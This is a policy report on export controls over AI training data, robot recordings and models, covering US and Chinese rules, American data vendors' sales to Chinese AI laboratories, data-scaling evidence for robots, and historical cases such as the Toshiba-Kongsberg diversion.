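In January 2020 BIS tried controlling the tool instead of the data. It began requiring a licence to export certain software for training neural networks to find objects in geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, to any country except Canada. The entry covered only software specially designed for this purpose that did all of the following:

- gave the user a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or house, and examples of what was not that object
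- adjusted the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
- trained a neural network on them
- used the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern

The definition was clear enough for an exporter to apply, but very narrow. It didn't cover software that skipped the rotation step, or the general tools for training neural networks, which companies already gave away and which a competent programmer could use to build something similar.

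The entry did not cover the labelled examples either. A company could use the controlled software domestically to label every aircraft in a million satellite images, then export the labelled images without needing a licence under this entry. Those images would probably have been worth more than the software to a foreign army with its own programmers.

BIS had put the software in a temporary category, where entries lapse after a year unless the bureau renews them or moves them to the permanent list. It renewed this one in January 2021 and January 2022. The rules allowed only two ordinary renewals, and only if the United States had proposed the control to the relevant multilateral group. To keep the entry beyond January 2023, the head of BIS had to find that doing so served national security or foreign policy. Otherwise, the software would revert to EAR99 and need no licence for most destinations.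 No matching Wassenaar entry seems to have followed in those three years, so companies in other member countries could sell similar software without a licence unless their own governments had added a control.

American officials turned to trained models next. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since abandoned, covered the weights of unpublished models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations, but it had no entry for the data used to train them.

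### Whether China's robot rules cover data

Announcement No. 63, China's robot rules of 30 November, lists data-collection systems for legged robots but not the recordings those systems make. The recordings could still need a licence if they count as "technology" under entry 2E905.

China's export control rules could be read to cover training datasets. Under the 2020 Export Control Law, controlled items include related technical documents and other data. Announcement No. 62 of 2025, a rare-earth control that China later suspended, defined technology and its carriers to include design drawings, process parameters and simulation data. Developers also produce a lot of simulation data when they train robots, but the Commerce Ministry presumably meant data from simulations of refineries and magnet plants.

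But that definition applied only to the rare-earth announcement, and most of its examples describe how to make something. A video of a robot emptying a dishwasher does not describe how to make a robot. The ministry also named the collection systems in its robot rules, so it could easily have named the data too.

Whether export controls cover a recording probably depends most on its content. If a Chinese company records every joint angle and motor command as its robot dog crosses rubble, a foreign engineer could use the file to reconstruct part of the robot's walking controller. An official could reasonably classify that file as motion-control technology. The engineer could learn much less from camera footage without the commands.

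The entry also covers only technology specially designed for legged robots, so it could cover recordings from a humanoid but should not cover those from an arm on a wheeled base. The exemption for basic research is limited to motion and task control. A university might therefore need no licence to share walking data for such research, but it could need one to share unpublished data on how a humanoid's hand grips a cup.

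The announcement itself does not exempt published technology. A Chinese laboratory that puts its robot recordings online might therefore have to rely on an exemption elsewhere in Chinese law. Until the ministry explains its position, cautious companies will probably apply for a licence or keep their data in China, so the rule could discourage some exports it was not meant to cover.

### The draft technology catalogue of October 2026

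In July 2026 China seemed to be preparing to control training data directly. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry was consulting companies about such controls. The OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, refers to "key training data" and names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies consulted. Both accounts may well be based on the same newspaper report.

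The draft that followed on 16 October appears less direct. In Announcement No. 48, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted, 23 of which concern AI. CSET, which translated the 2025 version of the catalogue, explains that banned technologies may not leave China at all, while other laws set out how companies can get approval to export restricted ones.

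The draft treats data mainly as a reason to control a model. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a detailed summary of the annex, the draft would ban exports of large models that provide services after training on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". These clauses apply regardless of a model's parameter count, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. Otherwise, the draft restricts the core technology of large models that meet any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability.

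荣 mentions no entry for datasets themselves, but the summary does not cover all 23 AI technologies, and the ministry's own description includes an "information processing" category that could include something on data. Most likely, the draft controls models made from sensitive data and leaves the data to other laws.

China's data-security rules already require companies to pass a government security assessment before sending important data abroad. Important data is roughly data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, and core data is a smaller, more sensitive class. The draft would stop companies from avoiding the assessment by training a model on important data in China and exporting the model.

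This could make ordinary street video more important than the usual export control tests suggest. China's 2021 rules for the car industry classify video of a vehicle's surroundings as important data if it shows faces or number plates. If the catalogue uses the same definition, exporting a large driving model trained on such video could require a licence, even if nobody intended the model for a weapon. The entry covers only "large models", and it is unclear how large a model must be to qualify.

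The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) adds that future open-source releases can get automatic licences. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model ranked in the world's top ten, which the new rules would not really restrict because its developer has already published the weights. The exemption would not apply to Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than two trillion parameters. If the same approach were applied to data, a published set of robot demonstrations would be exempt, but a company would have to tell the ministry before publishing a new set covered by the catalogue.

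Remote access is mostly outside the draft as well. The commerce ministry told journalists that the central question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer can use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the model stays on the Chinese company's servers. The draft also excludes small versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, though the company can get an automatic licence if it uses its own cloud there.

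This boundary is sensible if the aim is to keep ownership of the technology in China. It is less useful for keeping a capability from a foreign army, which could use a model through a front company's account or collect its outputs to train another model.

### Finding a transfer that crosses no border post

Customs officers can hold a suspicious robot at the port, but uploads don't go through customs. Brockmann points out that training data and models are almost always transferred intangibly, so enforcement depends on investigations, including audits that use digital forensics.

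The export of a dataset is hard to detect from its size alone. For example, 10,000 hours of robot recordings from three cameras, each producing 5 megabits a second, come to about 68 terabytes. A company could send this abroad in just over six days over a connection of one gigabit a second, or give it to a traveller on four hard drives. Companies that train AI models routinely move this much data. Encryption hides the contents from the network operator, who can see only how much data went to which address. The company may not even need to send the files, since a partner abroad can access them with a password to its cloud storage.

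Some breaches are accidental. Brockmann says that companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters, or that a control list or catch-all provision covers their data. A robotics student who shares a folder with a colleague in another country is unlikely to think of this as an export.

An audit works best if the company keeps good records. Access logs can show which account downloaded which files, when, and from what network address. If an overseas subsidiary downloaded 60 terabytes in the week after a foreign customer paid an invoice, the auditors have strong evidence of a transfer. They can also compare digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to show that a file found elsewhere is an exact copy, but this fails if someone has resized the images. The dataset's owner can also plant a few distinctive false records in each customer's copy, so that a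 leaked version can be traced to the customer who leaked it.

Auditors cannot tell from the logs whether the subsidiary then passed the files on, and the network address may belong to a service that hides the user's location. A recipient can also train a model on the data and then delete it. The auditors may still be able to punish the exporter, but they cannot recover what the model has learned.

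China's interim registration system should give auditors records to check exports against. Since 16 October, exporters of the 40 technologies have had to register before they transfer ownership, license the technology for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must report the recipient, the country, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. 玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading AI companies, registered and then proceeded with open-source releases and overseas licensing. But exporters decide for themselves whether the rules cover them, and well-known companies with a lot to lose, like these two, are the most likely to comply.

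China has also tightened the rules on companies that invest abroad. Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, a law firm's review, explains that investment rules in force since 1 July 2026 extend technology controls to transfers made as part of an overseas investment and impose obligations on data exports. The law may therefore cover files that a Chinese robot maker sends to its own staff at a new laboratory in Singapore.

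### The American order on two Anthropic models

An American order of 12 June 2026 is the best recent evidence that a government can control an intangible product. The Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* says the order barred foreign nationals from the models, called Fable and Mythos. The order caused a temporary worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not immediately verify where its users were. Even knowing their locations might not have been enough, since some foreign nationals live in the United States.

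The shutdown was brief. Lawfare reports that the models returned on 1 July, and the Shenzhen trade bulletin of 6 July lists the department's withdrawal of the order. Outlook India says that only the controls on Fable eased, after Anthropic added safeguards, and that Mythos remained limited to selected American organisations. These accounts could all be right if the order ended but the companies and officials involved still restricted access to Mythos.

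The order took effect quickly because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, and every user had to connect to them. Officials did not have to find any copies. They also did not have to define a class of software, because they could name two products. A serious drawback was that American customers lost access too. A company that could already tell American users from foreign ones would have had less need for a complete shutdown.

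A government could give a similar order to a company that sells robot recordings. The order would stop new downloads, but customers would keep the files they already had. It would be more effective if the company had kept the files on its own servers and let customers train their models there. Even then, customers who had already downloaded a trained model would keep what it had learned from the recordings.

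China has also acted through a company's ownership. 荣 describes how Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Manus's technology was as easy to copy as any other software, but the buyer was a large public company and the founders presumably still had ties to China. A broker selling a few terabytes of tank images from a rented server would have much less to lose by ignoring such an order.

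## Commissioned training data: sales, restrictions and substitutes

Once a foreign customer has downloaded a dataset, no government can recall it. Governments have more influence over companies that make data to order, because customers keep ordering more. American companies now make data for Chinese AI laboratories, though mainly for language models and the agents built on them to carry out tasks on a computer, rather than for robots.

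### Files and services

Buyers of commissioned training data return to the seller for more, whereas the buyer of a finished set of 50,000 labelled photographs needs nothing further. For example, a laboratory may find that its model makes mistakes with company accounts. It asks a data company for help, and the company hires accountants to write practice tasks and marking rules. The laboratory trains its model on these, looks at the mistakes that remain and orders more.

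Much of this work goes into reinforcement learning environments, the software in which a model learns by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success. seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes an environment as a packaged program with built-in tools, which a laboratory can connect to its model. A second program, the verifier, checks whether the model completed each task. Some laboratories build the environments themselves and order only worked examples, made to their specification.

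*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, describes how the American company Mercor hired 256 former consultants, bankers and lawyers to produce one recent set of simulated firms. Each worked for five to ten days, for a total of at least 1,280 working days. A convincing copy of an office messaging program costs around $300,000.

A laboratory that loses its supplier keeps the training environments it has already bought, but they become less useful as its model improves, because a model learns little from tasks it can already do. Cutting off the supply of new environments can therefore still hurt the laboratory.

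The two kinds of sale overlap. According to *The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter article based on Forbes reporting, data companies develop methods on custom projects for American laboratories, then use those methods to make standard packages for several buyers. These packages earn the best margins, and a Chinese laboratory that buys one can skip months of trial and error.

### What Chinese laboratories buy

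Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for reinforcement learning environments.

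In November the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine companies in connection with Chinese laboratories: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. The evidence varied by company, and ChinaTalk did not establish that all nine sold environments.

The known revenues account for only a small part of the $500 million. Mercor earned about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, so its Chinese revenue that quarter was probably $6 million to $8 million, or around $30 million a year. AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring Chinese revenue. If both figures are right, the other companies must sell more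 than $400 million a year to the six laboratories.

The $500 million estimate is possible, but a Chinese estimate makes it look high. In *大模型数据的隐秘江湖*, an article on the business site Huxiu, Z Finance (2026) puts China's entire core budget for high-end training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan ($300 million). The two estimates may define the market differently. Anyone planning a restriction should still treat $500 million as a rough guess by people in the trade, some of whom have an interest in making the market look big.

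It is unclear whether Mercor's Chinese business is shrinking or growing. The company's chief executive put the Chinese share of revenue at under 1 percent, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a December report for the Russian business site RB.RU. But The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor will open an Asian office next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients.

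The data Tencent sought to buy at a machine learning conference in Seoul included cybersecurity, finance and self-improving AI. ChinaTalk identified cybersecurity and biology as areas of possible dual use but did not establish that American companies had sold environments in either. None of the reported sales involves data for robots or drones.

### Dagher's argument for a restriction

Dagher wants the US government to bar American data companies from selling to listed Chinese AI developers, and to make the companies check every other buyer's ownership and purpose. The argument holds only if the data is valuable, China cannot replace it cheaply, and existing law can cover the sales.

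The data seems valuable. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, believes that environments from Surge AI played a large part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Mercor tested the value of its own data more directly by training Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model, on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. The model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16 percent to 27 percent. Mercor was advertising its product and presumably chose a test that suited it, but a gain of that size from fewer than 2,000 tasks would be worth paying for.

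The claim that China cannot replace the data is weaker. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75 percent of the market. Dagher also quotes Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's. But Lambert also reported that Chinese laboratories often find it better to build environments themselves, because the data on sale is poor (quoted in bayesiansapien, 2026). An American ban would do less harm to laboratories that build their own.

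Chinese suppliers are also raising money quickly. UniPat, a company less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating a $300 million investment from Alibaba, Tencent and others at a valuation of $2.5 billion (黄 and 王, 2026, *AI 数据公司凶猛*). 黄 and 王 think China's data companies trail America's by six months to a year. A detailed recording of someone doing office work sells for about 10,000 yuan in China, so 1,928 examples would cost roughly $2.8 million, which a large laboratory can easily afford.

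Quality is the harder problem. Z Finance describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the workers at the end of the chain earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The supplier did the first 5 percent carefully and filled the rest with padding. Buyers have responded by training models with and without each supplier's data and blacklisting suppliers whose data does not improve the model. An American ban would give buyers another reason to pay good Chinese suppliers well.

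Other countries can supply some of the work too. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that the Australian company Appen increasingly serves Chinese model builders. The accountants and engineers who write the tasks are mostly freelancers, and a Chinese company can hire an accountant in India as easily as Mercor can.

Dagher anticipates part of this, arguing that even if China could replicate the data, doing so would take scarce computing power and labour. That is a fair argument for using controls to make China use those resources, but it gives little reason to expect a long delay.

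### The Data Security Program

The legal tool Dagher has in mind is the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which grew out of an executive order of February 2024 and took effect in April 2025. It prohibits or restricts deals that would give China and five other countries large amounts of sensitive personal data on Americans. For example, it is illegal to sell a Chinese company genomic data on more than 100 people or precise location data from more than 1,000 devices. Violations can bring civil or criminal penalties.

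The programme does not cover most AI training data, because the rule excludes data that "does not relate to an individual", including trade secrets. For instance, an accountant's worked example is about a made-up company, so the programme does not cover it. Dagher therefore proposes a new executive order and a new rule on "covered AI development services", with lists of data types and Chinese developers that officials could update.

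Free-speech law limits how far such a rule can go. The Data Security Program rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, whose Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of this amendment. Dagher hopes to avoid conflict with it by regulating the service of making data to a customer's specification and exempting anything available to the general public.

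Existing rules give this distinction some support. US sanctions regulations have long limited the exception to material that already exists when the parties make their deal, so a commission to write new tasks would fall outside it. The Data Security Program also limits the exception to expressive material, such as films and publications, and excludes technical or functional data. A court could still decide that a lawyer's written analysis of a contract is expressive, regardless of who commissioned it.

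The standard packages are a bigger problem for the proposal. A finished package that a company sells to four laboratories is neither made to one customer's specification nor available to the public. If the rule covers only custom work, a data company could guess what Chinese buyers want, make it first and sell it afterwards, but extending the rule to finished packages would remove some of its legal protection. Chinese laboratories reportedly buy these packages most eagerly, so much of the rule's effect would depend on exactly how it defines the data it covers.

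Dagher is more convincing on enforcement. Data companies have a handful of large customers rather than millions of small ones, so a check costing a few thousand dollars is trivial beside an order worth $1 million. Under US law, whistleblowers in such cases also receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, and data companies employ tens of thousands of contractors who are potential whistleblowers. Many of them may not know which laboratory they are working for, but the managers do. Policing these sales is much more like policing sales of data-centre servers than sales of $249 computer modules.

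观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) reports a simpler approach from Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, who said that data companies wanting US government contracts should stop helping Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list of those it links to the Chinese military. Surge AI has had small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor won a federal contract in July. Mercor could give up 1 or 2 percent of its revenue with little difficulty. A company with large Chinese sales and no government work would carry on as before. Scale AI walked away from a deal with ByteDance on national security grounds in 2024, and its rivals kept selling.

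Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restrictions would also hurt open-source AI in the United States, because only two or three companies are rich enough to build their own networks of experts. His reasoning seems to be that sales to China help pay for data that smaller American laboratories also buy. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times objects in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) that everyone would pay more. But it also concedes that American companies offer "high-end, expert-level" data while Chinese ones are strong in large-scale basic labelling, which lends some support to Dagher's view of who would lose more.

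### Rules on helping foreign armies

American law restricts somewhat more than Dagher suggests when the customer is military. In a May policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that Americans may need a licence to provide any support or service that helps train an AI model for a company headquartered in China, if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Companies cannot escape the rule by deliberately staying ignorant of the model's use. A data company that writes tasks for a Chinese spy agency's model would therefore be taking a serious legal risk.

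The statement does not mention ordinary military uses, such as a supply robot for an infantry unit. Separate State Department rules on arms exports partly fill that gap. They require permission to help foreigners develop listed weapons, and the department's policy is to refuse it for China. An American company that labelled tank images for a Chinese missile seeker would probably break those rules.

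The remaining case is a data company that sells to a civilian laboratory that also works for the army. The existing rules depend heavily on what the seller knows, and the company may know nothing about the military work. Dagher's list of barred developers would avoid this problem, as the country-wide chip controls of 2022 did.

### How companies collect robot data

Little of Dagher's argument applies to robots. Language models learned from text that was already on the internet, but nobody had a reason to record millions of hours of joint angles before developers began training robots on them. Developers now get robot data in three main ways.

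The most direct way to collect robot training data is teleoperation, which means recording the robot while a person steers it by remote control. Some operators wear motion-tracking suits or sensor gloves and, as China Brief describes, repeat the same action thousands of times. The recordings match the robot exactly, but each hour of data requires a robot and at least one person.

First-person video is cheaper because it needs no robot, only someone wearing a camera while cooking or assembling parts. But the video contains no motor commands, so developers have to estimate the person's hand positions and translate them into movements for a gripper with a different shape.

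In simulation, a virtual robot practises tasks, often alongside thousands of copies. Once the software works, each attempt costs almost nothing. Simulation is less reliable for tasks such as folding cloth, because software models soft materials and friction imperfectly.

The best-known collections differ enormously in size.

| Collection | How people made it | Size | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
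| Ego4D (2021) | 931 people wore cameras in nine countries | 3,670 hours | researchers who accept a licence |
| Open X-Embodiment (2023) | laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot | over 1 million demonstrations | anyone |
| DROID (2024) | teleoperators used identical arms at 13 institutions | 76,000 demonstrations, 350 hours | anyone |
| AgiBot World (2025) | teleoperators used about 100 robots in China | about 1 million demonstrations, 2,976 hours | anyone, for non-commercial purposes |
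| Generalist AI's collection (November 2025) | an American start-up recorded people and robots handling objects | 270,000 hours | the company only |

Makers of robot training datasets rarely publish what they spent. If each usable hour cost $100, a figure assumed here for illustration, AgiBot World would have cost about $300,000 and Generalist's collection $27 million. The real cost per hour could easily be several times higher where variety matters. DROID's 50 collectors took a year to produce 350 hours, or seven hours each, because they kept moving the robots between 564 different scenes. Even at $1,000 an hour, a collection as large as AgiBot World would cost about $3 million, which is a small sum for an army.

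China has made data collection part of its industrial policy. China Brief reports a push to collect data in Beijing, Henan and Jiangsu in September 2025, and a 130,000-square-foot collection centre in Tianjin that it calls the world's largest. Three organisations in Hubei set up a centre for touch data, which is especially scarce. AgiBot sells recordings from a "data foundry" in Shanghai's Zhangjiang district, according to a headline in Agent Phenomenology.

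China Brief nonetheless lists data quality among the constraints on Chinese robot makers. This is consistent with Scale AI's estimate that China has around 90 percent of the robot data on the market. Good robot data is scarce everywhere, so China could dominate the small market for it and still not have enough for its own use.

### How performance grows with data

Performance in many kinds of machine learning improves along a power law:

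error = k × N^(−b)

Here N is the amount of training data, and k and b are constants that researchers measure. Each doubling of N brings the same percentage improvement, so each successive improvement takes more data than the last.

Lin, Hu and colleagues found roughly this pattern for robot arms in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested the resulting models over 15,000 times on real robots. Performance depended on the number of different rooms and objects in the data. Once they had enough demonstrations in a room, recording more there hardly helped. Four people could collect enough data in one afternoon to teach a robot two tasks, which it then performed with about 90 percent success in new rooms with unfamiliar objects.

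A power law makes partial denial rather ineffective. Suppose each doubling of the data cuts a robot's failure rate by 20 percent, and an army's robot fails 10 percent of the time. Export controls that halved the army's data would raise the failure rate to 12.5 percent. To raise it to 20 percent, they would have to remove almost nine-tenths of the data. Few controls on files could do that, especially when the army can record replacements.

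Data from one robot can also help another. The Open X-Embodiment project, which Google DeepMind organised with academic laboratories, trained one model on pooled recordings from many robots. On robots with little data of their own, it succeeded about 50 percent more often on average than the models those robots' laboratories had built. A larger model, tested on skills that appeared only in a different robot's recordings, succeeded about 76 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for a version trained without the pooled data. Removing that robot's recordings from the training data lowered the rate to 43 percent, which is good evidence that the skills had transferred.

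Controls that depend on the type of robot are weaker when data recorded on one type can help train another. China's new rules cover technology for legged robots, but a recording from an arm on a wheeled base may help train a humanoid's arms. Most of these experiments used similar arms with simple grippers, however, and a recording of kitchen tasks is unlikely to help a four-legged robot learn to cross rubble.

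Developers hardly need recordings to teach robots to walk. *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (Rudin et al., 2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation by running thousands of copies in parallel. On a single graphics processor, it learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough terrain in about twenty, and the result worked on a real robot. A ban on datasets would therefore have the least effect on robot dogs, which have attracted the most interest from armies and whose military use is the best documented.

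### Whether denial would slow robots or agents

An American ban on exporting robot data would probably have almost no effect on China. Chinese suppliers already dominate the commercial market, the main open datasets can no longer be withdrawn, and an army can record rough ground or armoured vehicles using its own training areas and tanks.

The United States has somewhat more leverage over the training tools. China Brief finds that leading Chinese humanoid makers, including Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, use Nvidia's software and models for training. Nvidia used artificial data to update one of its robot models in 36 hours, when collecting data by traditional methods would have taken months. But Nvidia has released much of this software and many of these models openly, so controls could only withhold later versions. Chinese developers would lose time and convenience but could still build on the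 current tools.

Combat footage is the one kind of data that is hard to replace. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system had collected 2 million hours of drone video from the front. A peacetime army cannot stage that variety of weather, camouflage, smoke and jamming. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it might find such footage very valuable, although Russia could share its own. Ukraine hardly needs an export control to keep its archive from Russia's partners, because it decides who gets access.

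A ban on commissioned data for language models and agents could have more effect, because American companies lead in expert work, China's suppliers are perhaps a year behind, and each improved model needs harder tasks. Chinese laboratories would probably lose some months and pay more. The delay could be shorter if they have already stocked up on standard packages, or longer if managing experts is as difficult as the practitioners Dagher cites say.

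Chinese laboratories would also have other sources, such as distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Instead of paying an engineer to write 10,000 solutions, a laboratory can ask an American model for them. Dagher cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Chinese laboratories resort to distillation because China's own data industry is immature. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the same companies could no longer buy from Mercor, they would have more reason to distill American models, so a ban on data sales without better protection for models might just shift them from one source to the other.

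Distillation cannot replace training environments. It trains a student model on a teacher's answers, but a model that practises in a good environment can improve beyond any answer it has seen. Distillation is also less useful for robots, because companies rarely offer public access to models that output motor commands. A developer can still reduce human work by using a strong language model to label video or break a task into steps.

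Training data could also be stolen. A breach at Mercor exposed 4 terabytes of data, according to 黄 and 王, and led Meta to suspend its work with the company. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that the US government should help protect data companies as it already helps defence contractors. That seems worthwhile even without a sales ban, because better security would protect customers' secrets, and it would make any ban more effective.

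### China's limits on outgoing data

American advocates of a ban often point out that Beijing is already moving toward its own controls. Dagher mentions the Chinese commerce ministry's reported consultation with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Roko's Basilisk goes further and says, on thin evidence, that Beijing has concluded that expert training data belongs on a control list.

The Financial Times report on training data is easy to confuse with a Reuters report published two weeks earlier, on 8 July. The Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), describes meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) about foreign access to models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Quartz (2026) notes that these talks had no timeline and might lead to nothing. According to Webull's *Alibaba,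 ByteDance Join Regulatory Talks As Beijing Tightens Grip*, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also considering limits on foreign downloads of model weights. The draft catalogue that followed in October mostly treats sensitive data as a reason to control a model.

Beijing also wants some of its data used abroad. AInauten's *China Wants Its Data to Power the World's A.I* describes an effort to get Chinese datasets into foreign chatbots, which would spread the state's political framing. A government can sensibly publish text that serves its image while withholding factory recordings that help its robot makers, but it would need rules to distinguish the two. China has so far published no rules specifically for robot recordings.

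If China stopped selling robot data, American buyers would mainly face higher prices. At Scale AI's estimated cost gap of 60 percent, a dataset that costs $10 million to collect in China would cost about $25 million in the United States. A start-up might struggle with that, but a large company would not. Generalist AI alone had recorded roughly 90 times as many hours as AgiBot World by November 2025, and was adding about 10,000 hours each week.

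## How much past controls slowed their targets

Most past export controls disrupted supplies for months, and good evidence that one slowed a capability for years is rare. These cases give some idea of how quickly targets adapt, but nobody can yet know how long a foreign army would need to replace Chinese actuators, or a Chinese laboratory to replace American training data.

### The unobserved alternative

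To measure a delay, historians need to know when the target got a capability and when it would have got it without the control. They can often establish the first date, but they have to guess the second.

Simple before-and-after comparisons can get the direction of the effect wrong. In July 2019 Japan announced stricter licensing for sales to South Korea of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits on chips. According to Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, Korean imports of Japanese photoresist then rose by 92 percent in a month, apparently because chipmakers were stockpiling. Two months later imports dropped by 66 percent as buyers used up their stocks, and after a year they were back to normal. Depending on the month chosen, a comparison could suggest that the control increased trade or that it cut off most of the supply.

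Economists try to estimate what would have happened without a control by comparing the controlled trade with similar trade that the control did not affect. Suppose a country's imports of a controlled gear fall by 60 percent, while its imports of an uncontrolled gear from the same supplier fall by 20 percent because of a recession. The estimated effect of the control is then a drop of 40 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if imports of both gears would have changed by the same percentage without the control.

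The effect of export controls is hard to isolate because they usually coincide with other policies and events. South Korea subsidised domestic chemical makers after Japan announced its controls, and Russia faced banking sanctions and a war economy along with export controls. Extra production from a subsidy counts as an effect of a control only if the government introduced the subsidy because of that control. Officials rarely say whether they did, and may not know.

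### Machine tools for Soviet submarines

From 1950 the United States and its allies used an informal committee called Cocom to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. The controls appeared to work well. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of a 1987 report by an American expert panel, judged that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology and was not catching up.

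It is unclear how much of that lag came from export controls. The panel also blamed Soviet institutions, which gave factory managers little reason to try new methods and separated researchers from the people who might have used their work. Despite the controls, Soviet agents fulfilled more than 3,500 requests for foreign equipment and papers between 1976 and 1980, about half of those made, according to internal documents that a KGB officer passed to the West in 1981. The Soviets estimated that about 70 percent of the items were under export control. The panel suspected that relying on outdated Western equipment had widened the lag, in which case looser controls would not have closed it.

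The panel thought losing a few units of most products did little harm, because Soviet factories usually lacked the processes to copy them. It made an exception for "keystone equipment", machines that can make large quantities of other hardware. Its example was the precision grinder for ball bearings, which the Soviet Union had bought legally.

The most notorious diversion of the period involved machines of this kind. In 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to sell a Soviet trade organisation four milling machines for cutting ship propellers. They could control nine axes of movement at once, but Cocom allowed no more than two. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controllers. According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), both companies told their governments that the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad. King's College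 London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that each machine was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes, yet no Japanese official noticed that it did not match the export permit. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines as well, disguised as drilling machines.

One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to counter it. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported another Pentagon figure of at least $1 billion. King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion for the alleged damage, so none of these figures is very reliable.

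The higher estimates are especially suspect. CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account by an officer who worked on the affair, says that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines. American officials also contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. If they became quieter before the sale, the machines did not cause the improvement. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment of the same kind, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

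Keeping these machines from the Soviet navy might therefore have delayed quieter submarines by anywhere from almost no time to about a decade. The evidence on cost is better. The Soviet buyers paid $17.4 million for the four large machines, or about $4.35 million each. Wrubel puts the value of such a machine at $4 million to $5 million, so the buyers evidently paid little or no premium for breaking the rules. Two of the machines were in place by December 1983, less than three years after the contract.

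### Three chemicals for South Korean chipmakers

Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports to South Korea are much easier to study, because the date is clear and both countries publish detailed trade statistics. Japan cited national security, but the announcement followed a dispute over South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. The restrictions covered photoresist; hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used in displays. Exporters needed a separate licence for every shipment. Kim's figures compare the 18 months before the announcement with the 18 months after.

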